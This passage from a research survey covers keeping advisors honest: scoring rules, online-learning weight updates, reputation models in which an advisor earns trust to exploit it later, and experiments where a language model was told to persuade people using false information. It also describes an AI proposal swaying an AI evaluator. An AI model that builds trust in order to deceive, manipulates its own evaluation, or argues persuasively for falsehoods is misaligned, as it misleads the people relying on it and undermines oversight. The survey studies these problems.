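An advisor may recommend an action without giving probabilities. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) describes scoring such an advisor by the value its recommended action turns out to have had, whether or not the learner followed it. An advisor scored this way does best by recommending the action it believes is most valuable. The score requires full feedback, so it fails for the doctor. Della Penna points to randomising, compensation, zero-sum scores and indirect measures that don't depend on the choice for such cases.

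When the results are hard to judge, the advisor may also influence the evaluation. In Della Penna's example, a company asks for proposals to move its computer system to a new platform. If one AI model reads the proposals, picks a winner and later decides whether the work succeeded, a persuasive proposal can affect the verdict as well as the choice. Della Penna proposes basing the verdict on evidence the advisor didn't write, such as hidden tests and later audits.

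Suppose payments vary by at most L, and an advisor's stake in the decision is worth at most D to it. The evaluation may be open to influence or biased, which shifts the probability of any verdict by up to ε. Let m be the smallest expected amount by which honesty beats a lie under an independent evaluation. Della Penna proves that advisors will be honest if

m > D + 2Lε.

The factor of 2 allows for errors in evaluating both the honest report and the lie. With m = 0.25, D = 0.2, L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the right side is 0.30, so the condition fails. Multiplying all payments by ten raises m to 2.5 and the right side to 1.2, so the advisor does better by being honest. But if ε is 0.15, the same change raises the right side to 3.2, and the condition still fails. Larger payments can outweigh an advisor's stake in the decision, but they can't make up for an evaluation that is too easy to influence,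 because they also raise the reward for influencing it.

### True forecasts that mislead

An advisor can also mislead with a true forecast by grouping outcomes in a way that hides what matters. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software.

| Outcome | Value to the company | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
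| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software is worth 7.60 on average and the new software 7.45, so the company should keep the old one. But the advisor might report only that the new software works 75% of the time and the old software 70%. If the company then assumes that the outcomes within each group are equally likely, it values the new software at 7.75 and the old at 7.40, and switches. Both percentages are correct, but they don't show that most of the new software's failures are major. If the advisor had merged only the top two outcomes, the company would still have kept the old software.

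The company wants the simplest description that doesn't change its decision. Hudson and colleagues prove that no payment rule can reliably get this from a single advisor if the company sees only the advisor's report. Sometimes the simplest possible description is the right one, so the rule must give it the highest score. The advisor can then give that description every time, and the company won't know what was left out.

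Two advisors with the same beliefs can solve the problem. In the "second opinion" method, the first advisor proposes a grouping, and the second may split the groups further. The first advisor gets more reward for a simpler grouping, but it loses a large amount of reward to the second if the extra detail changes the decision. The first advisor therefore includes every detail that the second could use to change the decision and leaves out the rest. In a variant, the first advisor may reply with still more detail, and it avoids the loss if this changes the decision back.

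Hudson and colleagues tried their approach on images of handwritten digits, where AI models learned to reveal just enough pixels for a judge to recognise the digit. They also used language models to propose small sets of software tests, which helped a weaker model decide which of two programs was better.

### Advisors who want to be followed

Many advisors care less about payments than about being chosen again. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) gives the example of pollsters, whom the website FiveThirtyEight rates by past accuracy. A low rating can hurt a pollster's business, so pollsters may report more extreme figures than they believe to climb the ranking.

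Standard learning rules can encourage this even if they use a proper scoring rule. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner who follows each advisor with probability equal to its share of the total weight. The advisors forecast events that no forecast can influence. After each event, the learner multiplies every advisor's weight by 1 − η × (squared error), where η is the learning rate.

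Suppose 101 advisors have equal weights and η is 0.5. One believes an event has a 50% chance, while the other 100 report 0%. That advisor's chance of being chosen next depends on its report as follows.

| Advisor's report | If the event happens | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 1.72% | 0.87% | 1.294% |
| 66% | 1.85% | 0.78% | 1.313% |

The exaggerated forecast has a larger expected error but gives the advisor a higher chance of being chosen. If the event happens, the other advisors lose half their weight, so each unit of weight the advisor keeps becomes almost twice as large a share of the total. The advisor therefore gains more from doing well when its rivals do badly. The same rule would keep the advisor honest if it cared only about its weight and not its share.

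Freeman and colleagues fix this with a rule called Weighted-Score Update (WSU), which they based on a betting scheme. Each advisor's current share acts as its money, and in every round it bets a fraction η of that share on its own accuracy. The new share is

old share × (1 − η × (own squared error − average squared error)),

where the average gives each advisor a weight equal to its share. If two advisors have half each, η is 0.1, and their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.64, their new shares are 51.5% and 48.5%. The bets only move shares between advisors, so the total stays at 100% and the learner doesn't have to rescale anything. An advisor's new share falls in a straight line as its own squared error rises. To maximise its expected share in the next round, it must minimise its expected error, and the honest forecast does that.

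Rewarding honesty with WSU adds little to the learner's regret. With N advisors and T rounds, regret is at most 2√(T ln N), which grows at the best rate possible for general scoring rules. Freeman and colleagues tested WSU on forecasts of American football games from FiveThirtyEight's public contest, and it did almost exactly as well as the standard rule. The test used the same recorded forecasts for both rules, so it couldn't measure any benefit from forecasters being more honest under WSU.

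Sadeghi and Fazel extend the problem to a learner who follows several advisors at once. Treating every possible group as a single advisor would preserve honesty, but there are more than 2 million ways to choose 5 advisors from 50. One of their more practical methods adds random noise to the advisors' past losses and picks those with the lowest totals. Noise with thicker tails than a bell curve keeps advisors approximately honest, but bell-curve noise does not.

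### Hearing from one advisor at a time

It is harder to keep advisors honest when the learner hears from only one per round. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, give the example of an agency that chooses one forecaster for each event and pays them $1,000 to research it. The others do no research and make no forecast. Because the fee is fixed, a forecaster's future income depends on how often the agency chooses them.

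Freeman and colleagues adapted WSU to this case by adding EXP4's inverse weighting and reserved probability. The adapted rule, WSU-UX, still keeps advisors honest if they look only one round ahead, but its regret can grow as T^(2/3). Mortazavi and colleagues proved that a better analysis of the rule cannot remove this growth, because whatever settings the learner uses, some sequence of losses causes regret of at least order T^(2/3) once T is large enough.

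Honesty doesn't require this slower rate. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, trace the problem to the straight-line update, which cuts an advisor's share slightly too much when the estimated loss is large. Suppose η is 0.01 and the learner follows an advisor that had a 5% chance of being chosen and has a loss of 1. The estimated loss is then 20. Ignoring the average term, WSU-UX cuts the advisor's share by 20%, while an exponential rule like EXP4 would cut it by 18%. Zimmert and Marinov reduce the estimated loss by a fraction equal to η divided by the probability. Here that fraction is 20%, so the estimate becomes 16. The update is still a straight line in the advisor's loss, so advisors still do best by reporting honestly, and regret now grows as √(TN ln N). For ten advisors and a million rounds, that is about 4,800, compared with about 28,000 for the original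 rule, ignoring constant factors.

They also designed a rule called LB-Prod that doesn't divide by probabilities. It lowers the chosen advisor's share in proportion to its actual loss and redistributes the amount removed among all the advisors according to the squares of their shares. Its regret grows as √(TN log T), and no single round can change an advisor's share drastically.

In all of this work, the forecasts don't affect the events. If the learner also used them to choose between actions A and B, an advisor whose squared error would be lower under B could raise its share by steering the learner to B. Rules that account for this influence don't remove the advisor's preference for predictable actions.

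### Advisors who look further ahead

WSU and WSU-UX can fail to keep advisors honest when advisors care about more than the next round. An advisor's share in one round affects how much it can win or lose in the next, so its chance of being chosen two rounds from now is no longer linear in its current error. Freeman and colleagues found only tiny gains from lying in their examples, but they left open how to guarantee both honesty and low regret.

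*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) solved the problem with a lottery for penalty points. Before each round, the learner does the following:

1. For every past event, it draws one advisor at random, with equal chances.
2. It gives that advisor a penalty point with probability 1/2 + (loss/4), where the loss is the advisor's error on that event, on a scale from 0 to 1.
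3. It follows the advisor with the fewest points and breaks ties at random.
4. It discards all the points and runs the whole lottery again before the next round.

A penalty point can only reduce an advisor's chance of being chosen, and the probability of receiving one rises linearly with the advisor's loss. It also matters that the learner draws only one advisor per event. In the earlier example, the advisor exaggerated because its accuracy was worth more when its rivals were wrong. Here, the drawn advisor's rivals can't receive points for that event, so avoiding a point is worth the same to the advisor whatever happens. Komiyama and colleagues show that advisors may stop reporting honestly if all of them are eligible for a point on each event.

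The lottery uses little of the available information. For example, two advisors with average losses of 0.1 and 0.3 receive a point 52.5% and 57.5% of the time when drawn. The learner follows the better one with a probability of about 63% after 100 events, 86% after 1,000 and more than 99.9% after 10,000. With N advisors, regret is at most of order √(TN) log T, compared with √(T ln N) when advisors are honest anyway. For 100 advisors, the lottery's bound is more than four times as high even without the log T factor, ignoring constants. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that the log T factor comes only from their proof, but that every exactly honest rule must have regret of at least order √(TN).

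If the learner hears from only one advisor per round, it needs exploration rounds. In each round, with probability (N/T)^(1/3), it picks an advisor at random and adds the result to the lottery's data. Otherwise it follows the lottery's winner and ignores the result when judging advisors. For ten advisors and a million rounds, it explores in about 21,500 rounds, or roughly 2,150 per advisor. Advisors must not know which rounds are for exploration, because they would then have no reason to be accurate in the others.

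Regret under this method is at most of order T^(2/3)N^(1/3) log T. The learner can bring regret back to the order of √(TN) log T by paying for a second forecast in every round, from an advisor chosen at random, and using it only to judge that advisor.

The guarantee of honesty requires each advisor to believe that one round's outcome and rival forecasts give no information about those of later rounds. Suppose an advisor believes there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, while its only rival forecasts 90%. The advisor also believes that rain would show the rival's method to be unbeatable, and that a dry day would show it to be worthless. The advisor can only hope to be chosen later if tomorrow is dry, so it should forecast 0%. This is an awkward weakness because learners keep records in the hope that early results will show who will do well later, and advisors can draw the same conclusions about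 their rivals.

A learner may prefer to tolerate slight dishonesty. Sadeghi and Fazel describe an earlier result by Frongillo and colleagues, who showed that a standard exponential-weights rule keeps the forecasts of forward-looking advisors within a distance of order 1/√T of their true beliefs, while regret stays at the order of √(T ln N). Over 10,000 rounds, that distance is about one percentage point, ignoring constant factors. Slow learning limits the exaggeration. In the example with 101 advisors, lowering the learning rate η from 0.5 to 0.02, which suits 10,000 rounds, reduces the advisor's best report from 66% to about 50.5%.

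## Advisors who earn trust in order to exploit it

Rewarding accuracy keeps an advisor honest only while the rewards outweigh what it could gain by misleading the learner. An advisor that expects to gain more by deceiving the learner later may give good advice for a long time to win the learner's trust. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies this problem for a learner who does not know whether an advisor is a friend who shares the learner's aims or an enemy who opposes them, and who can judge only by the advisor's actions. The advisor becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes when it is best for an advisor to exploit its reputation by deceiving a learner who trusts it.

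### When deception pays

Suppose an advisor earns a fee of 1 in every round while the learner trusts it, and nothing once the learner has caught it deceiving. It values income in the next round at 0.9 of the same income now, either because it is impatient or because the relationship has a 10% chance of ending after each round. Continued trust is then worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

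The advisor stays honest if deceiving the learner would bring a one-off gain of 8, but deceives at once if it would bring 12. A more patient advisor, who values the next round 0.99 times as much as the current one, would deceive only for a gain of more than 100.

A good record at low stakes is therefore weak evidence about an advisor's motives. Honest and dishonest advisors behave identically as long as no deception is worth more than 10. A learner that starts out 80% sure that an advisor is honest should still be 80% sure after 20 good recommendations at these stakes.

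Learners often entrust more to an advisor after every success. Suppose the gain from a deception is therefore 1 in round 1, 2 in round 2, and so on. The gain first exceeds 10 in round 11, but the advisor still does better to wait. Deceiving then would bring 11, while waiting one more round brings another fee and a larger gain, together worth 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. Waiting remains better until round 19, after 18 successes. If the learner instead doubles the stakes each time, waiting is better for as long as the doubling continues, so the advisor holds back until the stakes stop growing and the learner has the most to lose.

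A cap on the stakes removes the temptation to deceive if it keeps the gain from any one deception below 10. In the auction described earlier, the limit on an advisor's wealth acts as such a cap. But the learner has to guess how patient the advisor is and how much it could gain, and a low cap prevents the learner from taking advice on the decisions that matter most.

A known last round creates a temptation even at modest stakes. The advisor who could gain 8 would stay honest in an open-ended relationship, but in the last round honesty earns only one more fee. A learner who is sure of this will ignore the advisor in that round. The round before then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

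Doubt about the advisor's motives can stop this unravelling. Suppose the learner gains 1 from good advice, loses 3 from a deception, and is 80% sure that the advisor is honest. The learner still gains 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average by following the advice in the last round, so the learner listens to the end, and a dishonest advisor waits until then to deceive. If nobody knows which round will be the last, the advisor always has some reason to keep the learner's trust.

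### An experiment on credibility

People do give up short-term gains to stay credible. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) put 690 participants into groups of five investors and one advisor. Each round offered a project with a quality from 0 to 5, which the investors could not see. An investor could keep 7 units, or invest and receive the project's quality plus the number of people who invested. Even if all five invested, they gained only when the quality was 3 or more, and broke even at 2.

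The advisor saw a signal of the project's quality, which was right 80% of the time, and told the whole group either to invest or not to. It earned 10 if everyone invested in a project of quality 1 or more, or if nobody invested in a project of quality 0. Otherwise it earned 2. At quality 1, the advisor therefore earned more if everyone invested, although each investor then got 6 instead of 7.

The groups first played ten rounds without advice, and by the end only 25% of investors were still investing. They then played 20 rounds with the advisor. In the 84 groups in the main comparison, an average of 0.81 of the five investors invested when the quality was 0 or 1, and 2.87 when it was higher.

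An advisor who cared only about the current round would recommend investing whenever the signal was 1 or more. Only 12 of the 84 advisors consistently did so. Another 24 recommended it only when the signal was at least 2, 20 required at least 3, and 28 followed no consistent rule. In groups that had largely stopped investing before the advice began, the advisors who required a signal of at least 2 later earned the most.

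Those advisors chose their own rules, so their success might have had other causes. But in 16 further groups, a computer made the recommendations using the bold rule, advising investment at any signal above 0. The investors earned significantly less than with a human advisor. The advisors earned no more, because the loss of credibility offset what the bold rule gained in some rounds.

Raising the accuracy of the advisors' signal from 80% to 90% increased their average earnings from 4.74 to 6.13 per round and investors' from 7.17 to 7.43. In another version, investors saw the signal after each round, so they could tell an honest mistake from a deception, but earnings did not change significantly.

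New investors who saw an advisor's record were also less likely to follow an advisor who had given the previous group more bad advice. But part of advisors' credibility came from the need to coordinate, since investing pays only if others invest too. Even when investors saw the same signal as the advisor, they responded strongly to the advisor's recommendations. A learner who acts alone does not have this reason to follow advice.

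The advisors in this experiment knew when the game would end. Cooper and colleagues prove that restraint in this game can last until shortly before a known final round, but not through it.

### Starting small

If an enemy dislikes giving good advice, the learner can expose it at little loss by starting with low stakes. Suppose an enemy loses 1 per unit of stake when it gives good advice and gains 1 per unit when it deceives. The stake is 1 in the first round, and the learner plans to double it after each success. The enemy gains 1 by deceiving at once, but only −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 by waiting a round. It therefore deceives immediately, when the learner has little to lose.

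If the learner plans to triple the stake instead, waiting earns the enemy −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, so the enemy pretends to be a friend. The learner can multiply the stake by at most about 2.2 per round and still expose this enemy. For an enemy who gains 4 per unit from deceiving, the limit is about 1.4. Raising the stake from 1 to 1,000 takes about 9 rounds at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one, so protecting against more dangerous enemies also delays the benefits of working with a friend.

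*Starting Small*, an experiment with a Prisoner's Dilemma played twice, rests on a similar idea, that the stakes should rise in the second round, but not by too much. Countries do the same when they reduce their weapons or withdraw troops in phases, an example given in a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants.

The learner must stick to its schedule for this to work. Once the advisor has passed the first test, the learner has good reason to believe the advisor is a friend and would like to go straight to full stakes. An enemy who expects this will behave well in the first round and deceive in the second. In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) found that partners who doubt each other's motives and set the stakes together start small even when their plan has to survive renegotiation. *Starting Small and Commitment* shows that when the plan is binding, good and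 bad partners separate quickly, and good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first.

*Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) considers a case closer to that of a learner and an advisor, in which one party sets the stakes each round without knowing how much the other would gain by betrayal.

Starting small does not expose the advisor who earns a fee of 1 per round, because that advisor is willing to give good advice while it waits. Rising stakes can instead give a party with hidden motives a reason to keep behaving well. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) reverses the usual roles, so that the advisor's motives are known and the person receiving the advice may secretly want a different outcome. Putting most of the stakes in later rounds encourages that person to act as the advisor wishes, to keep the advice coming. The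 larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes must be and the faster they grow.

### Threatening to stop listening

The calculation that an advisor would stay honest for gains below 10 assumed that the learner would never listen to it again after a deception. But if the advisor knows things that nobody else does, ignoring it forever also hurts the learner, and both would prefer that the learner start listening again.

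The advisor can anticipate this. Suppose a deception would earn the advisor 5. If the advisor expects the learner to ignore it for two rounds and then forgive it, the fees it gives up are worth only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so it gains by deceiving. To deter the advisor, the learner would have to ignore it for at least six rounds, and each of those rounds gives the learner another reason to relent.

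Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study which agreements survive when the parties can always renegotiate. Their main example is a politician who depends on a long-serving official, cannot dismiss them and has no other source of information. In theory, the politician could make the official entirely truthful by threatening never to listen again, and still always act as they pleased. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that the politician cannot get this result, or anything close to it, from an agreement that the two sides would never both prefer to renegotiate.

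The best such agreement for the politician is a compromise in which the official tells the truth and the politician sometimes chooses what the official wants, or an action between their two preferences. Similarly, a customer who wants honest advice from a salesperson may have to pay a little more or occasionally buy something that doesn't suit them perfectly. In one standard version of the model, the politician does worse as the official's preferences move further from their own, but still does better than with no advice.

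The proof assumes that the learner has only one source of advice. A learner who could easily switch to another advisor would lose little by carrying out the threat, so the threat would be more believable.

People may also remain unsure of an advisor's character after seeing a single lie. In Pei (2020), *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, an expert advises a long series of people, each of whom can see the whole record. Experts differ in how much lying bothers them, but in the outcomes that Pei constructs, even the most scrupulous sometimes lie. A less scrupulous expert can therefore exploit a good reputation, rebuild it by telling the truth for a while, and exploit it again.

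### How reputation distorts honest advice

An advisor's concern with its reputation can do harm even if the advisor doesn't want to exploit anyone. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) explains why experts rarely admit ignorance. In its model, a competent expert knows the answer to any question that can be answered, and an incompetent expert never knows the answer.

Suppose half of all experts are competent, half of all questions are answerable, and each question has two equally likely answers. If experts always admitted ignorance, two-thirds of those who said "I don't know" would be incompetent, so a learner would give an expert who said it a one-in-three chance of being competent. An expert who guessed instead would be right half the time, and the learner would then feel certain that the expert was competent. After a wrong guess, the learner would know only that the expert had not known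 the answer, and would again put the chance at one in three. On average, the learner would give an expert who guessed a two-in-three chance of being competent, twice the chance given to one who admitted ignorance.

Checking answers against the facts cannot stop experts from bluffing, because a competent expert facing an unanswerable question is in the same position as an incompetent one. Backus and Little show that checking whether the question was answerable can help. A competent expert recognises an unanswerable question and knows that this check would expose a guess, while an incompetent expert cannot tell whether the question is answerable and may still bluff. Other experts can sometimes make this check without attempting the question or waiting for a result, so it suits a learner with bandit feedback, who may never see whether the answer was right.

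Reputation can also make experts too cautious. In Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, an expert recommends a safe or a risky option, and only the risky option produces a result by which others can judge the expert. If success would raise the expert's reputation by s and failure would lower it by f, the expert recommends the risky option only when its chance of success is at least

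f/(s + f).

A junior expert who stands to gain or lose 0.2 needs a 50% chance of success to recommend a risk. A senior expert who could gain only 0.05 but lose 0.45 needs a 90% chance, and will reject many risks that the learner should take. The senior expert's few risky recommendations will then succeed more often, which looks like better judgement even if both experts know the same amount. A bonus for success adds to s in the formula, so a bonus worth 0.4 to the senior expert would lower the threshold to 50%.

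Lukyanov and Vlasova find this pattern only if failure becomes relatively more damaging as an expert's reputation rises. Otherwise, senior experts may take more risks than junior ones. How often the learner accepts risky advice does not affect the threshold, because it changes the possible gain and loss in the same proportion.

Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2019), in *Our distrust is very expensive*, describe the opposite distortion, in which good advisors take bad risks to prove themselves. In one of their examples, a scientist at a drug company can propose a trial at any time, but only a talented scientist ever has promising ideas, and only occasionally.

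Suppose a successful trial brings the company 10 and a failed one loses it 10. A weak idea with a 20% chance of success loses 6 on average, so a talented scientist should wait for a better one. But the longer the scientist proposes nothing, the more the company suspects a lack of talent, and a lucky success would end that suspicion. In the earlier model, by contrast, safe advice leaves the expert's reputation unchanged, so the expert can wait.

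The company may anticipate this. Deb and colleagues prove that if employing the scientist is worthwhile only when the scientist sometimes holds back weak ideas, the company never employs them, even if it is almost certain that they are talented. Bonuses for success do not solve this problem, but longer contracts can, because a scientist guaranteed several years of work has less need to prove themselves at once. The proof assumes that the two sides would work together efficiently once the company was certain of the scientist's talent. Without that assumption, the threat of a later breakdown in the relationship could lead the scientist to hold back weak ideas.

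### Warnings that cannot be checked once heeded

A learner who fully heeds a warning may never find out whether it was necessary. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) studies a technical advisor who warns a series of workers that their projects will be unusually difficult. Each worker can use the standard method, which fails if the warning is right and succeeds if it is wrong, or pay for an intensive method that succeeds either way.

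Suppose a good advisor's warnings are right 80% of the time and a poor advisor's 40%, and the workers think the advisor is equally likely to be either. If a worker tries the standard method after a warning, the probability that the advisor is good rises from 50% to 67% if the method fails and falls to 25% if it works. If the worker uses the intensive method instead, the project succeeds and the probability stays at 50%, unless an occasional outside review assesses the warning.

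As the advisor's reputation improves, workers become more likely to choose the intensive method and so less likely to test the next warning. They therefore gather less evidence about an advisor with a good reputation, even if the advisor earned that reputation by luck.

The advisor can strengthen this protection by withholding a project. Suppose a completed project is worth 1, the standard method costs 0.10 and the intensive method costs 0.82. After one confirmed warning, the next has a 67% chance of being right. The standard method then yields 1 − 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.23 on average, compared with 0.18 for the intensive method, so the worker tests the new warning too. This assumes the worker learned the standard method by watching the previous worker use it. A worker who has to work it out alone, at an extra cost of 0.10, would get only 0.13, so they choose the intensive method.

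Lashkery and Lukyanov describe a case where an advisor whose warning has just proved right holds back the next project for this reason. Nobody uses the standard method during the delay, so the next worker does not learn it and heeds the warning in full when the advisor resumes. The advisor in their model does not know how good its own judgement is. It wants the projects to succeed but also cares about its reputation. Outside reviews eventually expose a poor advisor, but this can take a long time. If reviews reach a finding on one project in 100, the learner waits an average of 100 projects for each piece of evidence.

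Testing a warning by ignoring it would give faster evidence, but it is a poor idea when the danger is irreversible.

### Second opinions

A learner can check advice without acting on it by asking another advisor. If the advisors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, as when the AI systems disagreed about 13 aneurysm patients. An advisor may also change its advice if it expects the learner to ask someone else.

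*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies this response when the second opinion comes from an AI assistant whose answer the advisor can predict, for instance by asking the same assistant. The learner estimates a number by taking a weighted average of its own starting estimate, the advisor's figure and, if it asks for one, the AI's figure. The advisor wants this average to be as close as possible to a target, which may be the true number or whatever number suits the advisor.

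Suppose a builder wants a client to settle on a budget of 100. The client's own estimate is 100, but an AI would estimate 80 if asked. The client gives the AI's figure twice as much weight as their own or the builder's. The best figure for the builder to quote depends on how likely the client is to ask the AI.

| Chance that the client asks the AI | Builder's figure | Client's budget without the AI | Client's budget with the AI | Average squared distance from 100 |
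|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | – | 0 |
| 50% | 108 | 104 | 92 | 40 |
| 90% | 128 | 114 | 97 | 28 |
| 100% | 140 | – | 100 | 0 |

The builder exaggerates to cancel the AI's influence. If the client always asks the AI, the client still settles on 100, just as it would have without a second opinion. If 80 was the right budget, asking the AI gave the client no protection. The builder misses its target by the most on average when it is unsure whether the client will ask. In this example, the average squared distance between the client's budget and the builder's target peaks at about 44, when the chance that the client asks is two-thirds.

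Liu and Sinchaisri also find that the advisor does worse when the learner trusts the AI more or when the AI's answer is harder to predict. A learner who suspects an advisor's motives should therefore not reveal whether it will seek a second opinion, and should seek it from a source the advisor cannot consult first.

The same exaggeration helps the client if the builder is right and the AI is wrong. A figure of 140 leads the client to the correct budget of 100, whereas an honest figure of 100 would have led to a budget of 90. But anyone who later compared the builder's figure with the true cost would conclude the builder had overstated it by 40%. A record of past figures can therefore make an advisor who was correcting for a bad second opinion look like one who overclaims.

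Liu and Sinchaisri used an online forecasting game with 69 participants to test how people combine advice. When participants saw recommendations from both a company's AI system and a personal AI assistant, they gave their own first estimate about a third of the weight and split the rest between the two. Adjusting one recommendation to offset the other's error made final forecasts more accurate on average, but did not remove the error. When getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some participants did not try to get it and others tried but failed, so an advisor cannot safely assume that people will use a second opinion whenever one is available.

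The learner in this model takes every figure at face value. A more suspicious learner could compare the advisor's figures with the AI's over many rounds. If the advisor's figures are higher whenever the AI's are too low and lower whenever the AI's are too high, the advisor is probably adjusting them to offset the AI's.

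## How people learn whether to rely on an AI advisor

The learning rules described so far prescribe how to use advice, while psychologists study how people actually use it, mostly in "judge-advisor" experiments. A participant answers a question, hears an advisor's answer and may then revise their own. Researchers record the first answer so they can see what the advice changed and, over many rounds, whether trust in an advisor rises or falls.

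When the answers are numbers, a common measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

|final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|.

If someone guesses that a stranger weighs 150 pounds, hears an estimate of 170 and settles on 160, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. When a question has only two possible answers, researchers count how often participants switch to the advisor's answer, or measure how much their confidence changes.

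Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. They also found that advisors acquire reputations quickly and may lose a good one more easily than they gain it. *Seeking advice* describes the underweighting of other people's estimates as the most consistent finding in this area, although averaging them with one's own usually works best.

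### When reliance is a mistake

*Context of advice* points out that many experiments use expert advisors, whose estimates deserve more than half the weight, and that the ideal weight is often uncertain.

Suppose a participant is 60% sure of one of two answers and an AI system gives the other. If the AI is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the participant's, its answer has a 73% chance of being right, so the participant should switch. If the AI is right only 55% of the time, that chance is 45%, and the participant should keep their original answer. A participant who doesn't know how accurate the AI is can't tell which case applies.

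*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) turns this into a requirement for experiments. Researchers can blame a poor result on bias only if they gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best response. That includes how the advice relates to the truth, how likely each answer is beforehand, and how researchers will score the choice. Researchers must also judge the choice by what the participant could have known. Taking an umbrella after a forecast of rain is not an error just because the day turns out dry. Hullman and colleagues found that only ten of 39 studies reporting flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions met the requirement in at least one version of the task.

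An experiment that doesn't establish how much people should ideally rely on an advisor can still compare groups. If people rely equally on a good advisor and a bad one, they have failed to tell the two apart.

### Four experiments with language models

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary.

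The model's track record varied by group. It argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in two of them or in none. Participants in some groups saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always opposed the participant's first answer, and the table shows how often participants switched to the model's answer.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Model always right before | Model right half the time | Model always wrong before |
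|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (386 people) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

When people got feedback, they relied much more on a model that had been right, but without feedback the model's record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, people without feedback relied slightly more on the consistently wrong model (48% to 38%), but that gap could easily be due to chance. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants might have differed. Experiment 3 removed that doubt by randomly assigning people to get feedback or not.

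Switching was less common in Experiment 3 because the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. In the first two experiments, it was a question on which the participant had little confidence. Anyone who switched in Experiment 3 therefore gave up a correct answer, and 67% did so when the model had previously been helpful. An advisor can exploit a good reputation in this way, and here four correct answers were enough to build one. When participants had no feedback to confirm those four answers, 38% switched.

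Following the model was a reasonable bet for those 67%, given what they had seen. The first four questions were also ones they had answered with great confidence, and the researchers had chosen two they got right and two they got wrong. With feedback, participants saw that the model had been right all four times and their own first answers only twice.

It is also hard to say whether 61% in Experiment 1 was too many. Suppose participants start with as much trust in chatbots as if they had seen one get nine out of ten answers right. After four errors in a row, their estimate of the chatbot's accuracy falls to nine out of 14, or 64%. Participants' average confidence in their own last answer was 21% on a scale where 0 means a pure guess, which corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right, so switching would still make sense. If they had instead started with trust equivalent to seeing one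 right answer out of two, their estimate would fall to one in six, and they should not switch. The experiment doesn't show which starting level of trust is closer to what participants had.

Participants in Experiment 1 rated the consistently wrong model only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, which suggests that many did not trust it much, yet most still took its answer. They also could not tell why it kept failing, rating honest mistakes and deliberate deception as almost equally likely even though the model had been told to mislead them. A learner who mistakes deception for error may keep consulting an advisor that will not improve.

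### Conversation, bare hints and human advisors

Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a line stating the model's answer. Across all groups, 17% switched after this bare hint, compared with 42% after a conversation. When participants received feedback, the model's record affected how they responded to hints too, with 25% switching if the record was good and 6% if it was poor. On the main measure, Jones and colleagues found no clear sign that conversation made the record matter more. People may have learned how often the source was right, while the model's arguments separately made them more likely to switch.

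Experiment 4 compared a language model with human advisors, who were other participants given the same instructions to persuade. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65%. The model already led in the first conversation, succeeding 83% of the time when it opposed the participant, compared with 50% for the human advisor.

A good record also helped the model more than it helped human advisors. In the last conversation, 90% of participants switched for a model that had always been right, against 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to tell apart. One possible reason is that the human advisors often explained correct answers badly. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One told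 a participant that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Participants might learn from feedback that such an advisor had been right but still have little reason to think the advisor knew the subject.

The four experiments produced 3,563 conversations, but each participant had only five, all in one sitting. Nobody earned more for being right. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, and the fourth recruited adults online. All the questions had definite answers, and the researchers chose them partly because people tend to get them wrong. A person who has used the same assistant for a year, on subjects they know, has far more evidence about whether to rely on it.

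### Agreement as a substitute for results

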